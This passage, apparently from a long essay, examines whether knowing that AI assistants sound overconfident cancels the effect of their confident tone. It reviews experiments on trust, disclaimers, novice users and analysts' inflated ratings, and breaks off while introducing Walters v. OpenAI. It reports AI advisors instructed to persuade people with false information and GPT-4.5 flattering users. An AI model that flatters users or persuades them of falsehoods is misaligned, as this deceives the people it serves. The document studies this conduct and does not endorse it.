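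The subject of a question also matters. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whatever the indicator, with averages of 3.60 for the medical answers, 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for the calculation. People may be more wary where a mistake would hurt them most, or the medical answers may have seemed less certain because they all ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional. Even so, people were not very wary, given that half of the medical answers gave a starting dose five times too large.

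Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, and correctness mattered far more than anything else. Trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator, partly because they had started out more trusting. Knowledge seems to have cancelled the effect of apparent confidence here, but it was knowledge of the correct answer, which someone who asks an assistant when the Humber Bridge opened doesn't have.

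### Having an answer at all

The most striking figures on AI advice are hard to connect with tone. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people without AI admitted they didn't know in 44% of responses, compared with 3% when AI was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, so the advice was evidently poor. When the researchers offered money for good answers, admissions of ignorance rose only to 8% and accuracy to 16%.

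These figures compare people who had AI advice with people who had none, so we can't tell from them whether the assistant's confident wording was responsible. To isolate the effect of tone, the researchers would have had to give some participants the same bad advice with hedges. People may have stopped saying "I don't know" simply because they now had an answer to give, and "possibly 1978" might have had much the same effect as "1978".

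Some evidence suggests that people like having an answer for its own sake. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers well below the true ones for accuracy. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged about 3 for false answers and between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals. A brief explanation helped when refusals were rare, but people still preferred the false answers. Someone filling in a form may copy down a doubtful date rather than leave the space blank.

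Tone is thus one of several things that can make an assistant seem sure or make people accept what it says. A user may know that the lack of a hedge in "The Humber Bridge opened in 1978" means nothing, and may succeed in ignoring it. But the assistant may still seem sure of the date because it replied at once, added a paragraph of detail about the bridge, and has a reputation for knowing such things.

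## Do warnings and experience stop users from relying on the tone?

If the cancellation argument is right, an AI's apparent confidence should stop affecting people once they know it is too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, with two online experiments of 126 participants each. Their AI showed its confidence as a percentage rather than through tone, but they told some participants that it was overconfident and observed how those participants used its advice.

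### Telling people that an AI is overconfident

Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got 65.1% right. After a participant picked a city, the AI named one and showed how confident it was, and the participant could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

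In the first experiment, participants did ten practice photographs with the AI, answered a survey about it and then did 30 more photographs, without learning the right answers. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident. The group's misuse rate, a measure of how much people relied on the AI when it was wrong, was 41%, compared with 28% for people with a well-calibrated AI. Accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points with the overconfident AI's help and by 11.9 with the well-calibrated AI's.

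In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice round whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they had understood. During practice, they found out after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. As in the first experiment, they got no feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

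This time 74% of the people with the overconfident AI (31 of 42) recognised its overconfidence. The other 11 had ticked the box but didn't describe the AI as overconfident in the survey a few minutes later.

The misuse rate in this group fell to 32%, close to the 29% among people with a well-calibrated AI in the same experiment. The gap shrank from 13 points to less than three, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. This is the best experimental evidence for the cancellation argument. The same kind of help made almost no difference to people whose AI was well calibrated, so the drop probably came from learning about the overconfidence, not just from practising with feedback.

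But participants also became more likely to disregard the AI when it was right (the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%). With the warning, the AI's help raised their accuracy by 8.0 points, which wasn't significantly more than the 7.2 points without it. People with a well-calibrated AI gained 12.5 points.

These participants discounted the AI's advice as well as its displayed confidence. That is a problem for the argument even if it promises only that people will stop being misled, not that they will make better decisions. Average trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the predictions were equally accurate in both. In the second experiment, people who trusted the confidence scores less also tended to trust the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65). Li and colleagues suggest that people may react to an overconfident AI as they would to an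 arrogant coworker.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap for the AI in the experiment was only 10 points. Participants who thought the example described the AI they were using would have discounted its scores by twice as much as they should. They could have corrected this using the accuracy figures shown at the end of practice, but those figures came from only ten photographs, too few for a reliable estimate.

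The experiments don't show whether the warning would have worked without the feedback, because everyone in the second experiment got both. The before-and-after comparisons also use two separately recruited groups. A percentage is much easier to discount than a tone. Someone who knows that an AI exaggerates by ten points can read 80% as 70%, but "The Humber Bridge opened in 1978" contains no stated confidence to adjust. Participants also didn't have to work out how sure the AI was, because it told them.

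### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Few users will ever read exactly how overconfident their assistant is; they are more likely to catch it making mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn from such mistakes in four experiments. They published their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance.

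Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI advisor. For example, one question asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reached half its day-ten size on day five or day nine. (The answer is day nine.) The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend and instructed it to be as persuasive as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant came to agree with it.

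The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison because the students who learned the right answer after each question were chosen at random. The fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly and felt very sure about, and the advisor always gave the wrong answer to it. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating that the assigned answer was correct. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

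| Form of advice | Record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust a bad advisor. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (48% against 38%, a difference that could be chance). Students who had learned from feedback that their advisor was usually reliable had good reason to trust it, but it then talked 67% of them out of a correct answer. That knowledge didn't help them notice that it was wrong this time.

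The hints are more relevant to tone because each was a flat statement, "the correct answer is" followed by an answer. Hints changed 17% of students' minds overall, and conversations changed 42%. Much of the advisor's influence therefore came from something other than bare assertion, most likely its arguments. Students could also quickly learn to disregard flat statements. When the hints were always wrong and students found this out each time, the share who followed a hint they disagreed with fell from 29% to 4% over the first four questions.

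That favours the cancellation argument, but those students learned that the advisor was wrong. It is harder for users of a real assistant to learn that it sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, and most of its answers give them no reason to suspect this. Jones and colleagues measured whether people followed the advisor. They didn't vary how sure it sounded or measure how confident people thought it was. An assistant told to win an argument also differs from one answering a question about a bridge.

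The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with participants acting as advisors. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisors persuaded 50%. From this and the earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and declines with experience rather than building up. Some of the AI's early advantage may have come from arguing better. Still, people's responses to their first piece of advice showed no sign that publicity about chatbots' mistakes had already made them wary.

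People can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants guessed the years of historical events and received advice in the form of a year with a range around it. Participants learned which advisors were better even though nobody told them the right answers. They may have noticed that an advisor who gave a very wide range was unsure, or that one who gave an absurd year knew nothing. Participants who roughly knew the date could also check whether an advisor was close. If an assistant says a bridge opened in 1978, the user gets no range, and the year is plausible. Even a user who roughly knows the date might not notice the error, because the answer is only three years off.

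### Knowing better and following anyway

A user can believe that an assistant is unreliable and still accept what it tells her. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the instructions told 123 students that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The students also got feedback after every conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question they had been unsure of, and the unhelpful advisor still persuaded 61% of them after giving four wrong answers in a row. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

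The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks. The students gave their ratings after the fifth conversation, when they had seen one more result, so they may have had a higher opinion of the advisor when they made their decision. They had also been so unsure of their original answers that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. Everybody read the same instruction to think critically, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect, but the advisor still had plenty of influence despite it.

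An advisor with a perfect record persuaded 95% of participants, while one that had made four errors in a row persuaded 61%. The errors reduced the advisor's influence, but 61% is still hard to explain if people consistently apply what they have learned about a source. In the second experiment, where 128 students got no feedback, the advisor persuaded about nine in ten whatever its record, even though the students rated the helpful advisor as wrong less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale).

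One explanation is that knowing how often an assistant is wrong doesn't tell a user which answers are wrong. If it says a bridge opened in 1978 and she has no idea of the date, 1978 is still her best guess. She can sensibly write it down while thinking it only 70% likely to be right. She has then fully corrected for the confident tone but still followed the assistant. Researchers who record only whether people follow advice will count her as misled.

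The explanations and details in an answer can also distract a user from her general belief that chatbots are overconfident. While a student works through a chatbot's explanation of why her sourdough starter was half its size on day five, she isn't thinking about the chatbot's record. If she asks about a bridge and the reply includes the designer's name and the length of the span, she may judge the answer by whether those details sound right.

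When people catch an assistant's errors, they may not lower their trust in it as much as they should. In the third experiment, some students talked to the advisor without getting feedback. Over the first four questions, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Although they resisted many of its false claims, they were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Similarly, someone who vaguely remembers the Humber Bridge opening in the early eighties might doubt an assistant that says "1978", but blame her own memory and trust the assistant just as much on her next question.

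### What disclaimers can do

The warning users see most often is a standing disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared ways to help people rely on language models appropriately, used a typical one. After every piece of advice, participants read a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the model might not know the full context. The reminder is sensible, but it doesn't mention the model's tone.

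The paper concedes that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect with long use, and suggests that disclaimers may work best for new users or in short exchanges. It also mentions showing them only when errors are particularly likely. Such a disclaimer would act as a hedge added by the service instead of the model. It would be much more useful than a permanent one, because its presence would be evidence that the particular answer is more likely to be wrong.

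*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues, on thin evidence, that disclaimers can backfire because users take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Its 52 respondents, mostly young and highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5, and its position made no significant difference.

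Respondents rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 on average when it was in bold, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People who report moderate influence from a missing disclaimer are probably guessing, so the ratings are weak evidence about the disclaimers that did appear. The claim that disclaimers increase trust comes from open-ended comments, including one from a respondent who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Todkar gives average trust ratings for each subject, but doesn't compare paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, as the title's claim requires. Still, the reaction is believable, since a restaurant that warns customers about a long wait may seem more honest about its food.

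Disclaimers may also protect companies legally, but that is a separate matter from whether they change how anyone reads "1978".

### When the assistant's confidence rubs off

An assistant's confidence can also change how sure users are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in their own prediction each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of about 80%, so it was well calibrated. The participants were right about 64% of the time.

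Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's when they worked with it. Some of this shift persisted after they stopped working with the AI, although they were no more accurate than before. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident than less accurate ones, but this weak relationship disappeared in the later stages. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised participants, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

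All the participants worked with the AI, so practice might account for part of the change. However, some of those who began more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice wouldn't readily explain. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence level widened the gap between their confidence and their actual accuracy.

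This is a problem for the cancellation argument, which is about how users judge the assistant. Suppose a user already thinks the Humber Bridge opened in the late seventies, and an assistant tells her flatly that it was 1978. She may know that the flat tone means nothing and still come away feeling that she knew the date all along. She can't discount the tone's effect if she has mistaken it for her own memory. The experiment doesn't show that this happens with tone, because here too the AI displayed a percentage. But the AI's confidence made most people worse judges of themselves even though it was accurate, so people can be affected without being wrong about the AI.

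Without feedback, participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's and was still closer in the final stage. Telling participants the right answer as they went along weakened this effect, and their confidence in the final stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review by Koch (2026), describes a related result from Fernandes and colleagues. People who used a language model on reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test scored about three points higher than expected without one, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Koch suggests that people can mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. That might happen with hedged explanations too, and the result as Koch reports it doesn't separate the effect of confident wording from that of having help.

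### When a discount goes out of date

A user who learns exactly how far to trust an assistant has learned this for only one version. If that version was right 70% of the time and its replacement is right 90% of the time, she will underestimate the replacement by 20 percentage points until something corrects her. If the replacement's hedges are also a better sign of when it may be wrong, she will miss those warnings too.

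Models change in ways that users could notice and misjudge. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. In comparable conversations, GPT-4.5 flattered people 40% of the time and GPT-5 8%. GPT-4.5 also occasionally gave in when defending a false answer, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. A user who had learned to expose GPT-4.5's mistakes by arguing with it might have taken GPT-5's persistence as a sign that it was right.

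Feedback would eventually correct her, but people mostly ask assistants about things they can't easily check. In the experiments without feedback, trust didn't move towards the right level on its own, and there is no obvious reason it would after an update. The participants whom Li and colleagues warned about their overconfident AI also got no feedback once practice ended, so if its accuracy had risen from 70% to 90% during the last 30 photographs, nothing on the screen would have shown the change.

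### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changed both what people believed about an assistant's overconfidence and how sure its answers sounded. Two studies cover parts of that design. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested disclaimers about an agent's limitations against an authoritative style in a user study. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines what happens when people learn about a model's limitations, and compares their judgments of the model with its measured performance. But people can't learn from a general disclaimer that an assistant sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

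In the simplest version, researchers would randomly divide participants into four groups. They would truthfully tell two groups that the assistant's wording has no connection with whether its answers are right, and tell the other two nothing about it. Within each pair, one group would read a flat answer ("The Humber Bridge opened in 1978") and the other a hedged one ("I think the Humber Bridge opened in 1978"). Everyone would then say how sure the assistant seemed and how likely the answer was to be right. Half the participants would get these questions in the opposite order, because being asked how sure the assistant seemed might make people think about the wording.

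The researchers would also need to check that participants had taken in the information, since a quarter of the people whom Li and colleagues told about an overconfident AI didn't repeat it back. They could ask participants how many out of 100 unhedged answers are right, and how many out of 100 hedged answers. Informed participants should give the same figure for both.

If the informed groups then thought the flat and hedged answers equally likely to be right, the repaired version of the argument would have passed its most direct test, even if the flat answer still sounded more confident. The original version would also need the two answers to sound equally confident. If informed participants believed the flat answer more than the hedged one, but by a smaller margin than the other participants did, knowing about the overconfidence would have weakened the tone's effect without eliminating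 it. The experiment could also show the overcorrection that Li and colleagues found, if informed participants rated flat answers well below the assistant's real accuracy.

Researchers could tell another group that all the other participants had read the same information about the wording. Comparing this group with those who had learned it privately would show whether common knowledge adds anything. It should if unhedged wording is a shared convention, like "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter, rather than an unreliable signal that each person can learn to ignore independently.

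Such an experiment would have to be large. Wu and colleagues found that plain responses moved people's beliefs five points further than hedged ones on a 100-point scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure) and each person rates one answer, researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that knowledge removes the whole five-point difference. For the same chance of detecting that it removes half, they would need about 12,500. Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 people for their experiment with one answer per person, so the smaller study is feasible. The larger one could use fewer people if each rated several answers, but they might then notice the changes in wording.

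## How do novice users fare?

A retired bridge engineer who has never used an AI assistant might ask one when the Humber Bridge opened. If it answered 1978, she would probably notice the mistake. Her grandson uses an assistant every day and knows that it sounds sure about everything, but he doesn't know when the bridge opened, so he could easily accept the date.

The engineer and her grandson are different kinds of novice. She is new to assistants and may take their tone at face value. He knows that the tone means little, but he is new to the subject and can't see the mistakes that would remind him of this. Step 3 of the cancellation argument, that users know assistants sound sure regardless of accuracy, holds for him but not for her, yet he is more likely to believe the wrong date. If she asks whether two of her medicines are safe together, she is new to both assistants and the subject.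 Even a pharmacist is in the grandson's position on most questions that aren't about medicines.

People who don't know a subject can also have trouble learning how often the assistant is wrong about it. Suppose an assistant gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, and that an expert notices 90% of the errors while a beginner notices 10% (the figures are invented). After 100 questions each, the expert has noticed 27 errors and the beginner three. If the beginner thinks he has caught them all, he will conclude that the assistant is right 97% of the time, when it is right only 70% of the time.

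### People who know little about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that 64% of 301 people surveyed online expected those who know more about AI to be keener on using it, while 17% expected the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

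The minority was mostly right. In six of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues used multiple-choice tests to measure AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge about AI, and compared people's scores with how much they used AI or wanted to use it. The table covers three of those studies and one in which they also asked what people thought of AI. The correlations are calculated from the published test statistics.

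| Participants | What the researchers compared with AI literacy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |
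| The same 1,000 | Belief that AI is capable | +0.15 |
| The same 1,000 | Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.11 |

These effects are modest. The undergraduates rated their willingness on a scale from 1 (not using the chatbot at all) to 5 (submitting its work as written). Students who got ten more of the 25 test questions right rated their willingness half a point lower on average. A correlation of −0.28 means that differences in literacy account for about 8% of the variation in how often people used AI.

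Careless answering could produce this link, because people who click at random fail the test and also report using tools they have never opened. But the link with past use barely changed when Tully and colleagues controlled for scores on a general knowledge test, which random clicking would also have lowered.

Researchers think people who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it because it seems magical to them. Someone who knows about training data can see how a program might predict which jokes people will find funny, while someone who doesn't may feel awe at a machine with a sense of humour and want to use it. The American Marketing Association's teaching summary of the research, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), says that selling AI as magic may also lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

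That would weaken the cancellation argument, but the results don't show it happening. Among the 1,000 online participants, those who knew less about AI felt more awe but thought it less capable. Colombatto and Fleming found that people judge how confident an AI is partly by how able they think it is. So people with low AI literacy might read slightly less confidence into "1978" than others do.

The type of task also matters. In their last study, with 1,006 participants, Tully and colleagues varied whether the tasks seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour. People with lower AI literacy were keener to have AI do the tasks that did, while people with higher literacy were keener to have it do tasks that seemed to need only qualities machines share, such as logic. Finding the date of a bridge looks much more like a task that needs only those shared qualities.

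None of this measures whether people believe a particular answer or whether its wording affects them. A student may let a chatbot write a poem about Venice without trusting the dates it gives. Tully and colleagues come closest to measuring trust in a comparison of 27 countries, where doubling a country's score for AI expertise was associated with about six percentage points less agreement with four favourable statements about AI. One of the four was about trust, but it concerned whether people trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. The expertise score was based on things like AI-related job titles and online coursework, so it is a poor measure of what an ordinary user knows.

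I think the most useful result for the cancellation argument is the one about past use.

The online workers who knew least about AI reported using it most, so knowing little about AI isn't the same as being new to it. Someone can use an assistant every week for years without learning that its wrong answers sound like its right ones.

These samples consist largely of undergraduates and members of online survey panels, so they are a poor guide to first-time users, children or older people. Findings about one of those groups also might not apply to the others. A child is usually new to both assistants and the subject of the question, while an older person may be new to assistants but know the subject well.

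### People who say they understand AI

Some evidence suggests that knowing about AI doesn't help, or even makes things worse. In an experiment that Koch's review describes, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*) had 246 Americans solve 20 law school admission logic problems with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

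Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21), although they did no better on the problems. The effect is small, since someone one standard deviation above the average in claimed understanding overestimated by less than one extra question out of 20. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about correlations of this size.

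Participants also rated how well they could appraise AI critically. This measure is more relevant to the cancellation argument, because it is roughly what people mean when they say they know not to trust a chatbot too much. Those who rated themselves highly were more confident in their answers on average (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no better at telling which of their answers were right (0.03).

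General self-confidence alone would produce this correlation, because a person who is sure of himself will rate both his knowledge of AI and his test score highly. The correlation therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge, whereas Tully and colleagues tested it.

Most researchers ask people to rate their own competence with AI instead of testing it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of these measures, covers 13 self-rating scales and only three performance tests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that results from the two kinds of measure don't match. A survey in which most users say they understand AI's limits would therefore be weak support for step 3.

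*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy workshop helped students manage their use of a language model better in a science task. It barely changed how they rated themselves, and their ratings didn't predict how they used the model or how well they did. The result suggests that teaching can change what novices do, which gives some support to the view that a confident tone stops misleading people once they know the chatbot is overconfident. But managing an assistant well involves much more than ignoring its tone, and a student could improve by checking more answers while still finding confidently worded ones more convincing.

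### Wrong answers on unfamiliar subjects

Few participants in the logic-problem experiment had practiced such problems. Only 13 of the 246 had taken the law school test before. Those 13 scored slightly lower than the rest, but the group is too small to show whether practice helps.

On average, participants did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone (13.0 against 13.65). Some must have rejected its wrong answers, but the group lost at least as much by rejecting right ones or making mistakes of their own. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on problems they got right and 77 on problems they got wrong, so they had little idea which of their answers were wrong. In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for judging their performance accurately and found the same pattern.

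Participants also estimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve without them. Some typed impossible numbers, which distorts the overall average, but the estimates look sound in two of the four groups the researchers formed by score. In those two groups, the average estimate rose from about 16.4 before the task to 17.8 after participants had worked through all the problems with ChatGPT, even though it got nearly a third of them wrong.

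This fits the hypothetical beginner who notices one error in ten. It doesn't show that the tone was the cause, because ChatGPT also gave reasons for its answers and participants never learned which answers were right. But a user who was supposed to learn from experience that the assistant was overconfident would have had 20 chances to do so here, and the experience moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

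An assistant seems to persuade people much more easily when they know less about a subject, or think they know less. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen an advisor fail four times in a row were still persuaded by it 61% of the time if they had been unsure of their answers, but only 21% of the time if they had felt very sure of a correct one. These figures come from separate experiments, and the gap overstates how much more the advisor influenced unsure students, who would often have switched answers anyway.

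Many of the chatbot users in the experiment by Warren and colleagues probably knew little about snake plants or blood-pressure drugs, which may be why signs of confidence affected their ratings about as much as whether the answers were true. When people can't check an answer against their own knowledge, its wording can be one of the stronger influences on what they believe, even if its effect is weak.

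Novices in a subject can also err by believing a chatbot too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at something tend not to be able to see that they are, to advice from AI. Someone who overrates his own ability may reject good advice, which is called underreliance. For example, he might insist that the Humber Bridge opened in 1975 after an assistant has correctly told him 1981. The assistant's confident tone should have persuaded him in that case, but it didn't.

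Less able people usually judge their own performance worse, but working with an assistant may change this. In Fernandes and colleagues' logic problems, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated their results by about 4.5 questions, and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. Sorting people by score exaggerates such a gap, because some low scorers were just unlucky. When the researchers used a statistical model to allow for this, they no longer found that less able people judged themselves worse. People at every level of ability overestimated their results, so being good at the task helped less than usual in judging how they had done.

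Koch suggests that this is because a beginner with an assistant can produce an essay that looks like an expert's. Her own essay would normally read like a beginner's, to her as well as to others, so she loses a clue that she is out of her depth. She may also have less chance to improve. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?* argues that people learn from feedback on their mistakes, and that a student who lets AI solve the problem makes no mistakes to learn from. If that is right, some people will remain novices in the subjects they most often ask about, however well they come to know the assistant.

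### How many users are new?

Even if every user eventually learned to discount a chatbot's confident tone, new users who hadn't would keep arriving. At its October 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) claimed that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A year later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", an increase of up to 400 million, or about 50%.

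The increase of 400 million weekly users is not a count of people new to AI. The weekly count also rises when someone who used ChatGPT once a month starts using it every week, or when someone switches from Gemini. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, the head of ChatGPT's consumer product spoke of roughly 100 million new users in each of two 30-day periods, but he was describing growth in the same weekly count. The increase can also understate the number of newcomers, because it leaves out those who replaced users who left.

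If ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, at least a third of the 1.2 billion in September 2026 weren't among them. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded 100 million for 2023, so at most about one in twelve of the 2026 users were using ChatGPT weekly then. Most users have therefore had much less time to get to know it than people who write about chatbots have.

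Suppose that half of the newer third of users take the chatbot's tone literally and that everyone else ignores it completely. Both shares are invented, and the second favors the argument that knowing about the overconfidence cancels its effect. One user in six, or 200 million people a week, would still take the tone literally. That number would fall only if newcomers learned to discount the tone faster than others arrived.

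OpenAI also says that its user base is becoming more global and diverse as it grows, while the participants in the experiments on wording were mostly English speakers in the United States. English-language news stories about overconfident chatbots may not reach many of ChatGPT's newer users.

### Investors who took "buy" to mean buy

Stock markets provide some of the best field evidence on what happens when some people know that a source exaggerates and others don't. Share analysts tend to rate companies too favourably, particularly when their bank is helping the company sell its shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange trading records to study how investors allowed for this bias.

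Large traders, who are mostly institutions, bought after a "strong buy" recommendation, did nothing unusual after a plain "buy", and sold after a "hold". In effect, they moved every recommendation down a grade. Small traders, who are mostly individuals, took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

An earlier version of the paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, adds that large traders discounted recommendations more when the analyst's bank had a stake in the sale, while small traders did not. Taking the recommendations literally also led small traders to make investments that did worse than comparable ones.

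The large traders are good evidence for part of the cancellation argument. They knew the language was inflated and acted on that knowledge with money at stake, which is stronger evidence than a correct survey answer. But their knowledge did not help the small traders. "Buy" kept misleading people outside the trade, even though the inflation was widely known within it. An average reaction would have described neither group, as in the invented example where 60% of users ignored the tone and 40% took it literally.

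The small traders may have had other reasons for behaving as they did. An investor can't easily sell shares she doesn't own, so doing nothing after a "hold" isn't clear evidence that she took the word literally. She may also have heard that analysts exaggerate without knowing by how much, or which banks were involved. The recommendations are still harmful under either explanation, since a half-informed investor who buys too readily loses money.

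The comparison with assistants is imperfect in several ways. Informed traders can work out what analysts' recommendations really mean, as informed buyers can with the estate agent's forecasts, but an assistant that states nearly everything with the same confidence gives its users no differences in tone to interpret. Large traders also have research staff and can watch the share price to see how a recommendation turned out, whereas someone who copies down the date of a bridge from an assistant may never find out that it was wrong.

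An analyst also has an obvious motive to exaggerate, which gives investors a reason to suspect some analysts more than others. An assistant has no apparent stake in whether the Humber Bridge opened in 1978 or 1981, so a user who looks for a motive won't find a reason to doubt the date.

Finally, users of assistants don't divide into the informed and the naive as neatly as traders do. A pension fund is a large trader whichever share it buys, but a retired engineer can correct an assistant about bridges and then believe what it tells her about her medicines. Small traders had this weakness with every recommendation they read. Almost every user of an assistant has it on some subjects, even users who know that assistants are overconfident.

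## Which user's reading decides whether an answer misleads?

When share analysts wrote "buy", small traders bought and large traders did nothing unusual. Whether the word misled investors depends on which investors we mean. People arguing about chatbots face the same difficulty, often because one is picturing a colleague who works in software and the other a grandparent.

The invented assistant that always sounds sure misleads two users in five, because 60% ignore its tone and 40% read it as they would a neighbour's note. Yet for the same answer, "1978", the median user's trust is exactly right, while the average user's trust is seven points too high.

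### Four possible readers

The actual user is the obvious choice, because an answer misleads a particular person and a researcher can ask her what she took from it. But her reading may depend more on her than on the wording. A man who thinks computers can't be wrong will be certain of the date even if the chatbot says "possibly 1978, but please check", and it would be odd to call that answer overconfident because of him. Similarly, if a user never believes anything a chatbot tells her, no answer would count as misleading when judged by her reading.

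Judging an answer by the average user's reading gives a single verdict that surveys can measure. But here the average describes no actual user, and it depends on who is in the group. People who ask an assistant about drug doses aren't a random sample of its users, and the average changes whenever a service gains many new users at once.

A reasonable user seems to solve the problem of the man who trusts computers too much, because no sensible person reads a hedge as a guarantee, and she is popular with courts for that reason. But she can't be used to establish step 3, the claim that users know about the overconfidence, because someone first has to decide what she already knows. If she knows that assistants sound just as sure when they are wrong, she will ignore the tone, and the cancellation argument succeeds by definition. If she doesn't, she has every reason to read a date stated without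 a hedge as she would read one from a person, and the argument fails.

The remaining option is to judge the tone by its effect on beginners, since anyone who offers an assistant to the public can predict that beginners will use it. This makes sense if the claim is that the tone can't mislead anyone. The objection is that wording chosen for beginners has drawbacks for everybody else, since hedges on correct answers lead some people to reject those answers.

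The claim that the tone misleads only the careless needs a reasonable user, and judges have had to describe one.

### The journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI*

The closest thing to a court test of the cancellation argument began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint, the document that sets out the accusations in a lawsuit. Riehl edited a news website about gun rights and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. The foundation had just filed the complaint against the attorney general of Washington state.

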